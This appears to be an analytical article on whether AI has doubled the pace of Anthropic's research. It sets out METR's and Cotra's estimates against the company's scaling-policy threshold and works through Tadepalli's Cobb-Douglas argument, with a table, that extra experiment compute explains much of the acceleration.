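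Anthropic's earlier public account was more cautious than its private one. In a risk report published in August, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

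The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

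Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR separately reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

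### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If the two had contributed equally, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. She allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

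Finding better methods takes labour and experiment compute. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so output grows with the square root of labour when compute follows its old trend. Finding methods 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates that it would take 10 times the labour by now.

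This is close to the 12 times that staff reported. But the polls can't confirm much, since people may mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, in which a fourfold speed-up means that AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and thinking. Its writer, Ryan Greenblatt, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached even a fourfold speed-up.

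Doubling research output alone may take a smaller speedup. In July a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as fast. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, the formula gives 3.5^0.55, or almost exactly 2. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because she requires methods to improve fast enough to double total progress while training compute stays on its old trend.

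She also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If experiment compute had also grown 2 to 3 times, labour would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, because doubling or tripling both inputs doubles or triples the output.

### Whether extra compute explains the acceleration

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible laboratory would have increased experiment compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each extra chip more valuable. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute could still have grown faster.

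Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the production function, which is Cobb-Douglas with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on R&D compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, and an extra chip adds 2.1 times as much as before. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the laboratory should buy more until an extra chip adds only what it did originally. This happens when compute has also grown fourfold, which makes progress four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI itself contributes 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and the extra compute contributes 36%.

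The result is sensitive to the price of chips. Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it could supply in 2026, so more chips for research meant fewer for customers or a higher bill from suppliers. If the cost of an extra chip rises in proportion to compute^e, the same reasoning gives:

AI's share of the combined gain = (0.55 + e) ÷ (1 + e)

| Cost of an extra chip when compute doubles | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
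|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 15% higher | 63% | 50% |
| 50% higher | 72% | 57% |
| Twice as high | 78% | 62% |

Tadepalli's headline claim that AI's share of the combined gain is below half therefore fails if the cost of an extra chip rises by more than 15% with each doubling of compute. But for AI's share to reach 80%, that cost would have to rise about 2.4-fold per doubling, which seems too steep. So even with expensive chips, extra compute could explain a substantial part of the acceleration.

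A laboratory may also be slow to move chips between projects. In the fourfold example, AI's share of the whole acceleration would return to half if compute had grown 2.8-fold instead of fourfold. AI's share also depends on the weight on labour, and would fall to 27% if that weight were a third, in line with researchers' share of the cost of developing models.

As a rough check, the figures given earlier from Anthropic's prospectus imply that the company's compute spending on training, research and internal use grew at least 2.5-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, even if none of the 2025 total went to serving customers. But chip prices rose during the year, and the figure includes training runs. Anthropic would also have bought more chips in any case, and only growth beyond the earlier trend could have caused an acceleration.

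Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. If that is typical, agents have removed coding as a limit on testing and made ideas and compute more important.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, an estimate of what would have happened without AI could fairly credit AI with both the faster researchers and the extra chips. METR's 80% may do that. Predicting the effect of a government cap on R&D compute requires separating the two, as Tadepalli does, because a cap would take away the chips but leave the agents in place. Tadepalli concludes that the case for such caps is stronger than METR's figure suggests. Both the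 44% and the case for a cap depend on whether Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than its old trend after October 2025, which monthly figures from before and after that date would show.
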